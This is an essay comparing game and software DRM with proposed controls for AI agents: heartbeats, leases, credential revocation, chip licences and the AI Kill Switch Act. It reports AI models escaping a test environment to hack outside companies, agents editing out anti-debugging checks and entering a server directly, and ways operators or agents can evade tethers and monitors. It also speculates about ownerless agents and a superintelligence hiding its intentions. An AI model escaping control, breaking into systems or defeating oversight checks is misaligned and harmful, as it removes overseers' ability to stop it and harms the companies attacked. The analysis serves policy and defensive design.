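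The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked about this.

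On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add this bill and two others on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Politico called this a "significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that only Scott's approval was still needed. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for more than half a century.

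In August 2025 Nvidia publicly opposed building kill switches into chips, arguing that hackers and hostile states could exploit them. An expiring licence reduces this danger because an intruder could not switch off a chip at once. But an attack like the one on Ubisoft's servers could still stop every chip if it lasted until their licences expired.

The company has been more willing to accept tracking. On 30 November 2026 it said that firms outside the United States that rent out its AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

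Tracking a chip does not stop it from working, but it could support a later licensing system. Petrie suggests that if inspectors found chips missing, the regulator could stop issuing licences for them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues likewise argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) that limits built into chips would be prone to fail without both tracking and supporting legal rules.

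### Why a running model exposes its weights

An operator who has the weights and an unlicensed chip can ignore all these controls. With open weights, anyone can be that operator, and the developer cannot take the weights back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version on its own servers. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

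Casper and colleagues also write that a user can easily switch off safeguards outside an open-weight model, such as a filter on its answers. A user could switch off a tether in the surrounding program just as easily. Developers can train safeguards into the weights instead, but enough further training can undo them in any model. *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* (Curry, 2026) reports that the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice removed the safeguards from open-weight models within minutes. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a larger study in which researchers tampered with all 21 open-weight models they tested.

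A developer can encrypt a model's weights so that a stolen file is useless without the key. But the model produces an answer by multiplying its input by its weights, and an ordinary processor can only do this with unencrypted numbers, so the operator's machine must decrypt the weights first. An operator who controls the machine can then copy them, just as players could record the data that Assassin's Creed II decrypted on their PCs.

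Some researchers have made the model itself depend on a key. In 2020, Pyone and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures whose pixels they had rearranged with a secret key. One version identified 94% of images correctly with the right key and 20% with a wrong one. But someone with 2% of the original training data could raise the locked model's accuracy by 20 percentage points by training it further. Xue and colleagues (2021) locked other small classifiers by altering only a few dozen of their weights, and further training partly undid that lock too. Any authorised user could also pass on the key.

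Secure hardware offers more protection. A flexHEG device could encrypt a model so that only certain other flexHEG devices could decrypt it, and the readable weights would never leave an enclosure. Every one of those devices would have to remain secure, because weights extracted from one would run on any suitable chip. If a developer sent a model to 1,000 devices, each with a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the weights (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak within a year would be 63%. Unmitigated Risk's timeline lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from a protected environment by observing encrypted data.

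Even if nobody broke the lock on a model's weights, it would protect the public only until somebody released an equally capable model with open weights. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models lag 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the gap at about three months in December 2026.

### Models that need permission for every answer

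The OML scheme, short for "open, monetizable, loyal", aims to let people run a model on their own machines without letting them use it freely. It began in 2024 as a white paper for Sentient, a start-up that combines AI with cryptocurrency technology. *OML* (Cheng, 2024) describes a system in which users would download a specially prepared model but need new permission from its owner for each input. The owner could charge for every answer and refuse dangerous requests. An agent built on such a model would have to renew its lease after every answer.

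The simplest version puts a signature check in front of an ordinary model. Cheng rejects it because users can find and remove the check, which is also the weakness of Google's `allow` and `dontAllow` functions. One improvement is to spread the check through the model, so that a failed check changes its internal arithmetic. For example, many models contain a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the user had no valid permission, the locked version could replace every number below one with one. The model would then give bad answers instead of stopping, much as Denuvo's missing numbers make a game misbehave. Cheng accepts that this only makes reverse engineering harder.

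The owner could instead encrypt the weights and release the key only to a trusted execution environment. Cheng objected that no AI chip with such an environment was commercially available, but Nvidia's H100, which has one, was released in 2023, according to Unmitigated Risk. The stronger objection now is that these environments can be attacked, as TEE.fail showed.

Fully homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the user's machine can run a model without ever decrypting its weights. The result is encrypted too, and only the owner can decrypt it. An operator could not remove this lock by editing the program, because the decryption happens on the owner's server. But according to Cheng, it makes a model about 1,000 times slower, so an answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take nearly three hours. It also works only on whole numbers, and converting the weights to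 whole numbers may make the model less accurate.

Cheng notes that even with a perfect lock, someone who can buy unlimited authorised answers can eventually reconstruct what the model does, for instance by training another model on them. The owner would therefore have to limit how many answers each customer could get. An operator using an agent for ordinary work might need far more answers than the limit allowed.

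### Fingerprints

Because these methods are slow, insecure or inconvenient, the first practical version of OML tries to detect unauthorised use afterwards instead of preventing it. The developer trains the model to give unusual answers to secret questions. These question-and-answer pairs, called fingerprints, work like the fake values that players reportedly added to their database of Ubisoft's server data.

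An investigator tests a suspicious service by asking it some of the secret questions. If an unrelated model had a 1% chance of giving the expected answer to each question, its chance of getting five out of five right would be one in 10 billion. A short test could therefore provide strong evidence of where a model came from. Cheng reports that researchers added 24,576 fingerprints to a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 without making it worse at ordinary tasks, and that the fingerprints survived further training.

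A determined operator can get around model fingerprints in several ways. Anyone who learns the secret questions can block them, and an operator with full access to the model may be able to spot fingerprints from its unusual behaviour. People with differently marked copies can combine them to weaken the marks, or train a new model on the old one's answers.

Fingerprints also work only if an investigator can send prompts to the model. This might be possible with an agent that answers emails from strangers, but not with one that works privately for its operator. If the developer gave each customer a copy with different fingerprints, a match could show whose copy had leaked, though not necessarily who was running it now. The developer could then sue that customer or refuse to supply them again, but could not stop the copy from running.

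## Heartbeats, leases and kill switches proposed for AI agents

Fingerprints can help a developer trace a stray copy of a model but cannot stop it. Engineers and legislators have proposed several ways to stop an agent, or at least to notice when it has lost contact with its owner. Some of these proposals reuse parts of software licensing, such as heartbeats and leases. The proposals differ mainly in who runs the component that acts when something goes wrong.

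| Mechanism | Who runs the component that acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat to a status server | The agent's operator | Labels a silent agent as unreachable |
| Lease with a supervisor program | The operator, on the agent's own machine | Pauses or kills the agent |
| Revocation of credentials | The services the agent uses | Refuses the agent's requests |
| Order under the AI Kill Switch Act | The company that hosts the model | Stops the model from answering |

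### A heartbeat that only reports silence

A firm with dozens of agents needs to know which of them are still working. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for this. Each agent registers with a status server and declares how often it will send a heartbeat, which can be every 1 to 300 seconds. If the server receives nothing for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent as unreachable and notifies anyone watching, typically through a dashboard.

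The server waits longer than one interval to allow for a lost message and some network delay. In one example, it marks an agent with a 10-second interval as unreachable 25 seconds after the agent's last message. With the longest interval, the delay would be twelve and a half minutes.

Marking an agent "unreachable" changes only the server's record of it. The server sends no command to stop, and the agent may be working normally behind a broken network connection. If the agent sends any message, the server restores its status. After a long silence (the draft recommends 24 hours), the server may treat the agent as offline and discard its current status, but this doesn't affect the agent either.

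Other programs can act on what the server reports. For example, a program that assigns work can stop giving tasks to an agent that a security filter has put in quarantine. The operator can also cancel the agent's permission to send reports, but that silences the agent without stopping it.

The operator runs the status server, so the protocol assumes that the operator wants accurate information. It assumes less about the agents, and includes an optional counter that exposes an agent whose work has stopped advancing but which still sends heartbeats. But Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised agent can keep sending normal heartbeats indefinitely. An operator who wanted to deceive a regulator could write a small program to send them in the agent's place.

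### A lease that ends early

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that stops agents when contact with a group of servers lapses. It is meant for agents that launch simulations on supercomputers, where a single command can commit thousands of hours of computing. Each agent runs under a supervisor, a small program on the same machine. The supervisor sends signed heartbeats to the servers, called coordinators, which vote on whether to grant it a short lease. The supervisor checks the lease ten times a second and, when it runs out, pauses the agent and every program the agent has started.

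The supervisor calculates the expiry time itself by adding the length of the lease to the time it sent the heartbeat, then subtracting a safety margin. Suppose a lease lasts 60 seconds, the margin is 5 seconds and the supervisor sends the heartbeat at 12:00:00. The lease ends on the agent's machine at 12:00:55. If the heartbeat takes two seconds to arrive and a coordinator starts counting then, the coordinator will treat the lease as valid until 12:01:02.

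The agent therefore stops seven seconds before its lease expires by the coordinator's count. If the supervisor counted from the arrival of the reply instead, a slow network would give the agent extra time. The supervisor uses a clock that only counts forward, so resetting the computer's date does not extend the lease.

KMS gives a Windows PC a lease of 180 days, while Metere tested agents with leases of ten seconds. Metere shut down two of the four coordinators while 16 agents, all using a model that ran on the same computer, were running simulations. Three coordinators had to agree on every lease, so the remaining two could not renew any. All 16 agents paused just under eight seconds after the shutdown. They resumed about two seconds after the coordinators restarted, so a false alarm of this kind would do little harm.

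In another test, a security device plugged into the computer, rather like a dongle, held the key that signed every heartbeat. When the device was detached, the supervisors killed all 16 simulation processes, the first within 0.3 seconds.

All this works only if the operator leaves the supervisor running. Metere states that the account that runs the job can stop the supervisor, and so can the machine's administrator. The agent then carries on without a lease. The coordinators detect the missing heartbeats and remove the machine from their list, but they cannot pause the agent. A site can run the supervisor under a separate account, which protects it from the agent but not from the administrator. The lease therefore helps an operator who fears that an attacker may hijack the agent, but does little to stop an operator who wants to keep the agent running.

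Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, launched in September 2026, separates the control from the agent more fully. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes it as confining each agent to an isolated environment and using separate hardware that can quarantine an agent that tries to leave. An agent that took over its own machine might still be unable to reach that hardware, but an operator who owns both the machine and the hardware could reach it.

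### Revoking credentials at the services an agent uses

During the pause in Metere's test, the model server finished answering a request that an agent had sent earlier. Pausing a program does not stop work it has already passed to another machine. An agent that uses outside services can leave much more unfinished work on other machines, but because it needs those services, its owner can also stop it by cutting off its access to them.

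Services such as email, payment systems and company databases require a credential, often a token (a string of characters that proves permission). *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, recommends putting a checkpoint, such as a gateway, in front of these services. The gateway intercepts each request, checks with a separate system whether the agent may make it, and blocks it if not. Like a server-held function in a game, the gateway runs on a machine that the operator does not control.

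A credential can also work like a lease. SPIFFE, an existing identity standard, gives programs short-lived identities and replaces them automatically. But South points out that it depends on controlling the infrastructure the program runs on. It is therefore hard to use SPIFFE to verify the identity of an agent on a stranger's computer.

South recommends deleting an agent's whole identity, along with its current credentials, when its owner retires it or suspects it has been compromised. The deletion has to reach every connected service. Deletion does not help if the agent has been using its owner's identity, which South describes as common, because the services cannot tell the two apart. Agents that operate a web browser the way a person does also bypass the controls that services place on requests from programs.

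*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains that even prompt revocation can come too late. Suppose an agent reserves goods and places an order in a queue. Its owner then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's program exit. A separate worker program can still take the order from the queue and complete the purchase, because the queue accepted the order before the revocation. Shutting down the worker may also be wrong, since it could be working for another owner as well, whose permission is still valid.

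In Zhu and Wang's solution, a central ledger first retires the owner's old grant of authority so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each service then installs a fence, a rule that rejects any later action relying on the old grant. The services also account for everything they accepted before their fences went up and for messages still in transit between them. The owner can receive a certificate that the old authority is finished only after these steps are complete. If a service does not reply, the result is "indeterminate", however long the owner waits.

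In a small test suite that used no real outside services, cancelling the task or retiring the grant alone did not prevent an action the agent had already scheduled, but retiring the grant and adding a fence did.

Zhu and Wang assume that an attacker may control the agent's planning and create long chains of helpers. Their guarantee still holds only if the gateways and the services' records can be trusted and the list of services is complete. It doesn't cover an account that the agent opened at an unlisted service. It also doesn't cover anything the agent can do on its operator's own machine, such as writing malicious code, because no service has to approve those actions.

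### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites two recent events as the reason. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Commerce Department had also used an export law to make the AI developer Anthropic shut down two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities. The sponsors thought this was an awkward use of export law and wanted a power designed for the purpose.

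*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) adds that OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for four days. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

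The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, applies only to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A large company with little AI revenue would therefore be exempt, as would a start-up in its first year of sales, however capable its model.

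A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from answering, cut off particular accounts or all users, and shut the system down. It would have 15 days to report a serious incident. The Department of Homeland Security could then order it to take any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

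The bill relies on a company receiving an order and obeying it. It does not create a tether, because it does not require agents to stop when they lose contact. An order can work well for a hosted model, which runs on the company's own machines, but it would fail if the model had already copied its weights to a computer elsewhere.

The bill might also not have covered the incident that prompted it. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing its models internally when they attacked Hugging Face. The government could argue that a test is no longer structured once the model is attacking another company. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports this argument because it requires a controlled environment, but the bill doesn't define "other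 structured testing".

The bill does not cover someone who downloads open weights and runs an agent at home. That person does not offer the model to others or earn $500 million from it, and the bill separately exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use. The department would have to update the definitions every year, taking into account how developers release their weights. It could lower the thresholds, but the exemption for personal use would remain. Someone running an agent at home for profit could lose that exemption, but the government would still have to find them and order them to switch off their own machine.

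The bill is less clear about a large company that sells access to a model and also publishes its weights. The company could not shut down copies that people had already downloaded, just as OpenAI cannot with gpt-oss-120b. If the bill requires companies to be able to shut down those copies too, no covered company could publish the weights of a model above the $100 million threshold. Otherwise, the kill switch would work only on the hosted version.

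Lieu's case for urgency was about hosted models. In an August interview republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), Lieu said Congress should pass the bill that year because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies. Congress had not passed it by late November, when Lieu became chair of the House Democratic caucus. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress takes over in January.

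### Agents that nobody owns

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, thinks society should prepare for agents that have no owner to switch them off. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball points out that the weights of the models that attacked Hugging Face never left OpenAI's computers, so somebody could always have shut them down. Ball expects later agents to spread their weights across many providers and pay for their own computing. Following the researcher Dawn Song, Ball calls them "self-sovereign". A tether has little meaning for such an agent because it has no owner to lose contact with.

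Ball thinks these agents are inevitable and argues that no regulation, including a ban on open weights, would prevent them. Some might escape during tests or from the companies using them. People with considerable resources have also told Ball that they intend to release such agents on purpose.

The last of these possibilities is the most persuasive, because it takes only one capable person with a suitable model. But a released agent may not survive. Ball notes that agents must pay for computing, and expects competition to push pay for ordinary online work down to little more than an agent's running costs. That would give agents more reason to turn to crime, though Ball is unsure how many would.

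Ball proposes an identity system in which every agent has a permanent identifier, linked to a responsible person if the agent has one. Businesses could refuse to deal with an unowned agent that committed crimes, and its assets could be frozen. Ball would let lawful unowned agents keep trading, fearing that a complete ban would push them all into crime, much as drug prohibition made the drug trade worse. Blycha and colleagues propose a stricter system, in which every agent is registered to an identified legal person and organisations admit only registered agents.

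Both plans, like the revocation of credentials, rely on the businesses an agent deals with to enforce them, so the operator need not be honest. But identities must be hard to replace, or a blacklisted agent could restart under a new identifier. Ball suggests that identifiers could be tied to the underlying model, so that enough crimes by some copies would shut out all of them. That would also punish lawful agents, and somebody could modify an open-weight model slightly and register it as a new one. Ball admits that nobody is close to building such a system and doubts that the United States could manage it.

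### Permission as a danger to liberty

Blockchain Commons, a group that promotes people's control over their own computing, objected to the off switch itself after the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It accepted that the immediate disruption was minor, since the models were only days old and Anthropic's others still worked, but it was worried that a government had switched off a leading model for every customer overnight. It argued that a capability which depends on someone's approval is a permission rather than a right. It expected identity checks and monitored sessions to follow, and advised people to own their models, hardware and keys.

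The Kill Switch Act gives this objection some support. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill defines a loss of control as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The bill's text is broader and includes a system's pursuit of any goal that its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum level of harm.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and the department would have five days to respond. The order would stay in force throughout, and silence would count as a refusal. Customers who had done nothing wrong could therefore lose a service for a week before anyone reviewed the decision. The bill does require a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and the company could go to a federal appeals court.

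The objection is strongest when a program affects only the person running it. An agent that sends email, spends money or enters other people's systems affects people who never agreed to it, and they have rights too. Controls at the services an agent uses interfere less with private computing than a tether on the operator's machine does. People can run what they like at home, and a bank can still refuse their agents. But governments could abuse these controls too. If every important service required an approved identity, a person who lost that approval could do little with a model they owned.

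## What the cases share and what they predict for agents

How long a licence check lasted depended mostly on what the user still lacked after someone removed it. The table gives the time from release to the first public break, whether other people could copy the break as a file, and what the seller gained from the delay.

| Case | What the user controlled | What the server or chip held back | Time to first break | Spread as a file? | What the delay bought |
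|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows KMS, 2007 | The PCs and the licence server | Nothing | About a year at most | Yes | Little, though firms kept paying |
| Spore, 2008 | The whole game | Nothing after activation | Under 24 hours | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Assassin's Creed II, 2010 | The game program | Fixed data sent during play | About six weeks | Yes | The best weeks of sales |
| Diablo III on PC, 2012 | The display and controls | The rules of the game | About ten years | Yes, as an incomplete substitute server | Most of the game's commercial life |
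| Xbox One, 2013 | Everything outside the main chip | Keys and start-up code | Over twelve years | No | The console's whole time on sale |
| Denuvo games, 2014–2026 | The whole game | A ticket made for one machine | From two days before release to well over a year | Yes | About a fifth of revenue if it lasted twelve weeks |
| Nvidia's RTX 3060 limit, 2021 | The card and the choice of driver | Signed firmware | Weeks | Yes, as Nvidia's own driver | No clear relief of the shortage |
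| Switch 2, 2025 | Everything outside the main chip | Keys and start-up code | Sixteen months | Yes, until an update | Sixteen months of sales |

People who had the complete program only had to remove the check, and then everyone could have the cracked copy. If part of the program was missing, the time to crack it depended on whether players could record that part, as with Assassin's Creed II, or had to write their own version, as with Diablo III. The consoles instead kept users from controlling the machine, and this protection lasted until someone found a mistake or a way to disturb the chip.

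The designer of a tether for AI agents should therefore ask what an operator would still lack after deleting the tether. If the operator would lack nothing, Spore is a better precedent than the Xbox One.

Agents' tethers may also be broken sooner than these times suggest. Crackers usually publish their work because they want recognition, so the public hears about a break soon after it happens, but an operator who has removed an agent's tether has good reason to keep quiet. A regulator could therefore see no breaks for years and wrongly conclude that the tether was holding.

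### Cases that do not fit

Many Denuvo games released between 2020 and 2025 went uncracked far longer than Assassin's Creed II, even though the whole game was on the buyer's computer. A shortage of skilled attackers probably explains much of this, and it probably also helped the Xbox One resist attack longer than the PlayStation 4 and 5.

Fear of an audit did more to make companies comply with their software licences than the licence servers, which an administrator could usually have defeated. Diablo III's online DRM worked on the PC, but pirates could copy the console version.

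A forecast for agents therefore has to cover the lock itself and also how many capable people will attack it, what they risk, and whether they can get the same thing elsewhere. AI is already changing the number of capable attackers.

### Cheaper skill and more attackers

Cracking a closed program usually starts with reverse engineering, or working out what compiled code does without its source. In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026) gave three AI agents 24 puzzles from hacking competitions held in 2025. Each puzzle requires finding a secret or an input that the program will accept, much like defeating a licence check. Each agent solved between 58% and 79% of the puzzles. All three took 7 to 32 minutes to solve one that only 2.1% of competitors had solved. Another program shut down if it detected a debugger (a tool for watching a program as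 it runs), so agents edited out the check.

Some protections still stopped the agents. None of them solved a puzzle that made debugging very difficult, and no human competitor had solved it either. The agents also tended to believe false clues and to persist with a plan that was not working.

Heavy obfuscation can stop an AI that is allowed only to read the code. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes an April 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover a password from 20 versions of a small program. It succeeded with eight, but with none of the seven that combined the most layers of protection. Successful attempts cost $2.39 on average and failures $4.83, so each recovered password cost a little under $10 including failures. Stronger settings made one version four and a half times as expensive to solve, but the model still solved every version it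 had solved before.

Elastic's researchers then used the same model to write new defences in less than a week. One wrapped the password check in 100,000 layers of encryption. This defeated the model because it could not run the program and had to imitate each layer slowly in its own code. A computer's owner can run the program and let it decrypt itself, so this defence would do much less to protect a licence check.

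Agents that can run code often don't need to understand the protection. *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to* describes tests in which Quarkslab, a security company, asked agents to recover hidden text from protected programs. The agents usually found the routine that decoded the text, copied it out and ran it separately. Quarkslab never saw an agent undo the obfuscation, but the agents kept finding ways around it. Recovering the text took about 45 minutes on average. The company concluded that obfuscation still raises an attacker's costs, and that AI mainly increases how much an attacker can do, because agents can work in parallel and overnight.

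Quarkslab advises defenders to tie the secret to details of the machine, as Denuvo does, and to return a plausible wrong answer when those details are wrong. The hypervisor bypass has already defeated this approach in games.

Even with cheap skill, though, a thousand people using the same model are not a thousand independent attackers, because they will mostly fail in the same places. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 88 puzzles. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 62% at about $2 per solved puzzle. Across all the models, 85% of successes came within five minutes. Giving several models more money, more rounds or instructions to persist turned only 10% to 15% of their failures into successes. The models mostly failed because they did not understand the program.

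A protection that defeats today's models may therefore survive a very large number of attempts, then be broken soon after a better model comes out. Progress is uneven, however. Claude Opus improved from 52% to 62% between versions 4.5 and 4.7, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved fewer puzzles than GPT-5. All these models are older than the best ones in late 2026, so attackers can now do more than these scores suggest.

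AI companies can refuse to help with cracking when the model runs on their own servers, but they lose that control once an equally capable model has open weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how long open models take to catch up in hacking skills generally. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, one of AISI's two tests had 70 tasks, including reverse engineering. On that test, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6, the model Elastic had used, about four months after Opus 4.6 was released.

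The research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months on 16 October 2026. Its *Open-weight models* names a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, as the best open model in cybersecurity. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests and different models, so the larger number does not show that the gap had widened since the summer. On either estimate, anyone who can afford the hardware gets a given level of skill within about half a year.

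*Acoda* (2026) describes a new defence, obfuscation designed to exploit how AI models work. It relies partly on their safety training, and the paper warns that it may work less well on models whose safety training is weak. Attackers can easily choose such a model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in one evaluation. Attackers can also retrain an open model to undo obfuscation, which *Acoda* lists as another limit. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* found that training a model specifically for this task worked better than training it broadly on compiled code.

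Whole games are still much harder than these exercises, but a tether may be a small part of a fairly small program. The operator may also be able to use the agent itself to do the programming, since many AI agents can edit software, including their own.

### A local agent that calls a hosted model

Many agents consist of a program on the operator's computer that sends each step of a task to a model on a company's servers. If the company stops answering when the owner's permission lapses, the operator can delete every check from the local program and still have no working agent. Recording old answers won't help much because, as in Diablo III, each new situation needs a new answer.

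A secret on a server is safe only while the attacker cannot get into the server, as a separate Quarkslab experiment with an Android app illustrates. Claude had to get the app's server to accept a request. It recorded genuine messages and sent them again, but the server rejected them because they were valid only for a limited time and needed a code that depended on information only the server had. Claude then noticed that the server was running on the same computer and got into it directly.

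A tether at the model provider should hold almost all the time for ordinary operators, as long as they use that provider. They would have to replace the model to avoid it, and most will have no reason to try. They are more likely to suffer from the tether's failures, such as an outage like Ubisoft's in 2010 or a wave of false refusals like Microsoft's in 2007.

Some determined operators will give the tether false information, as the hypervisor bypass did with Denuvo, but few are likely to attack the provider's servers. The provider can tell that an account is paid up and that a person or program is sending the expected heartbeats, but it cannot easily tell whether a responsible person is paying attention. It could require weekly identity checks, but these would annoy honest customers and stop some agents whenever their owners went on holiday.

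Others will switch models. Many agent programs let the user choose which model to call, so switching to an open one may only require changing a setting, much as pirates could turn to the console version of Diablo III. If open models stay four to seven months behind hosted ones, a tether on hosted models will restrict access to any given level of hacking skill for about half a year. An operator who always needs the newest model will remain under the provider's control for longer.

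### An agent and open weights on the operator's machine

If the agent program and the model are both on the operator's machine, the operator still has everything needed to run the agent after removing the tether. Spore is the closest case, but its crackers had to analyse compiled code. Much agent software is open source, so anyone can read the tether's code and delete it. A tether in such a program would be weaker than any of the game protections described earlier.

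A determined operator should therefore be able to run an untethered agent on the day the software comes out, and may not even have to remove a tether. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a GitHub count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024. Only a fraction of these would be agents, but an operator needs just one good agent program whose author never added a tether.

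A licence that requires the tether would not help much. Özcan and colleagues mention that people allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. If a company as large as Meta cannot enforce its licence, a volunteer who publishes an agent program has little chance of enforcing their own.

Ordinary operators are harder to predict. Many will leave the tether on if it causes no trouble, particularly firms with auditors. But as The Decoder notes, one attraction of open-weight models is that no provider can change them or shut them down, and a tether takes away part of that attraction. The history of game DRM suggests that many operators will look for a version without the tether the first time an outage stops their work, as the player who owned Heroes 6 considered doing when Ubisoft moved its servers.

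Training the model to stop when it loses contact would hide the tether better than putting it in the program's code, but further training can remove it. An operator could even remove it by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it for their own purposes, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

A developer might instead sell a closed model that runs on customers' machines with its weights scrambled. In one family of schemes, a trusted execution environment does a small part of the model's work, and an ordinary chip does the rest with scrambled weights. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) reports an attack that recovered the hidden structure of the scrambling in many published schemes of this kind and produced close copies of the protected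 models. Such light scrambling would only delay a determined operator.

### The same agent on a chip that demands a licence

A locked chip could make the second arrangement much stronger. If the chip stopped when its licence expired, deleting the tether from the agent would not help an attacker. Among the six consoles described earlier, attackers broke three within about two years and the Xbox One only after twelve. A licensed AI chip from a careful maker could plausibly go unbroken for any length of time in that range.

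Firms that own many of these chips will mostly comply, because they depend on the chipmaker for repairs and future supplies. The history of licence servers supports this prediction better than the history of consoles does. These firms will complain about licences that arrive late and chips that stop without cause.

AI chips are worth far more than games consoles, so they would attract well-funded attackers, including governments, but few hobbyists can afford one to experiment on. If the chips had a software flaw like the Switch 2's, somebody would probably find it within a few years, and every operator could then use it. A physical attack like the one on the Xbox One would spread much more slowly.

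Updates may protect these chips less well than they protected consoles. An attacker can study a security fix to find the flaw it repairs. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this with Firefox, whose developers publish fixes before users receive the update. The model turned fixes for six releases into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. Chip firmware is harder to study because its source is usually secret. But an operator who wants to attack their own chip can refuse the update and take as long as they need, unless the chip stops working without the update.

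Determined operators may prefer to avoid licensed chips altogether, and how easily they can do so depends on the model. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, according to Goniomma's *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026). At one byte per weight, it would fill the memory of 24 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. At half a byte per weight, it would need 12, still far more than most people own. Anyone can crack or copy a game on a home PC, but fewer people can run a model this large, and a regulator may be able to watch the companies that rent out suitable machines.

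This advantage seems to be temporary for any given level of ability. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. If that continues, a chip licence would keep a new ability from home users for up to about a year, and would then do little to stop anyone with an ordinary gaming PC from using it.

A chip licence is also poorly suited to tethering an agent to its owner. The chip can count its own work and check that its licence is current, but it cannot detect whether a particular agent still has an owner. An operator could keep every licence current and still use the chip to run an agent that nobody supervises. A regulator could require the chip to run only approved agent software, but that would restrict lawful users much more.

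### How agents differ from games

In the simple model based on Volckmann's figures, a game had earned 94% of its revenue after twelve weeks. But if an untethered agent could do harm at a steady rate for five years, a tether that delayed it by twelve weeks would prevent less than 5% of the harm.

Delay helps more when an ability does most of its harm while it is new. When AI models learn a new way to break into computers, for example, defenders can use the same models to find and repair the weaknesses first. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly argues that if closed models are safe, they will have about six months to warn people and prepare before dangerous open models catch up. A tether on each new hosted model could preserve that period, much as Denuvo protected each new game for its first weeks. But the period helps only if defenders use it, for example to update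 old computers.

Sellers can also tolerate many failures. Suppose a tether fails on 1,000 of a million agents (both figures are invented). A software company would lose few sales at that failure rate, but a regulator would have to consider that a few of the 1,000 agents might have operators who removed the tether because they planned to commit serious crimes. An untethered agent could also start other agents without tethers, whereas a pirated game doesn't copy itself.

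Whether a regulator can tolerate even one failure depends on the kind of harm. Astral Codex Ten expects governments to do little until somebody gets hurt and then to act very forcefully. It considers this bearable for hacking and even bioterrorism, where it thinks the first incidents will probably be limited, but not for a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready to take over. A tether that most operators keep could reduce everyday fraud and careless accidents, but it would be a bad choice as the only protection against a disaster that a single agent could cause.

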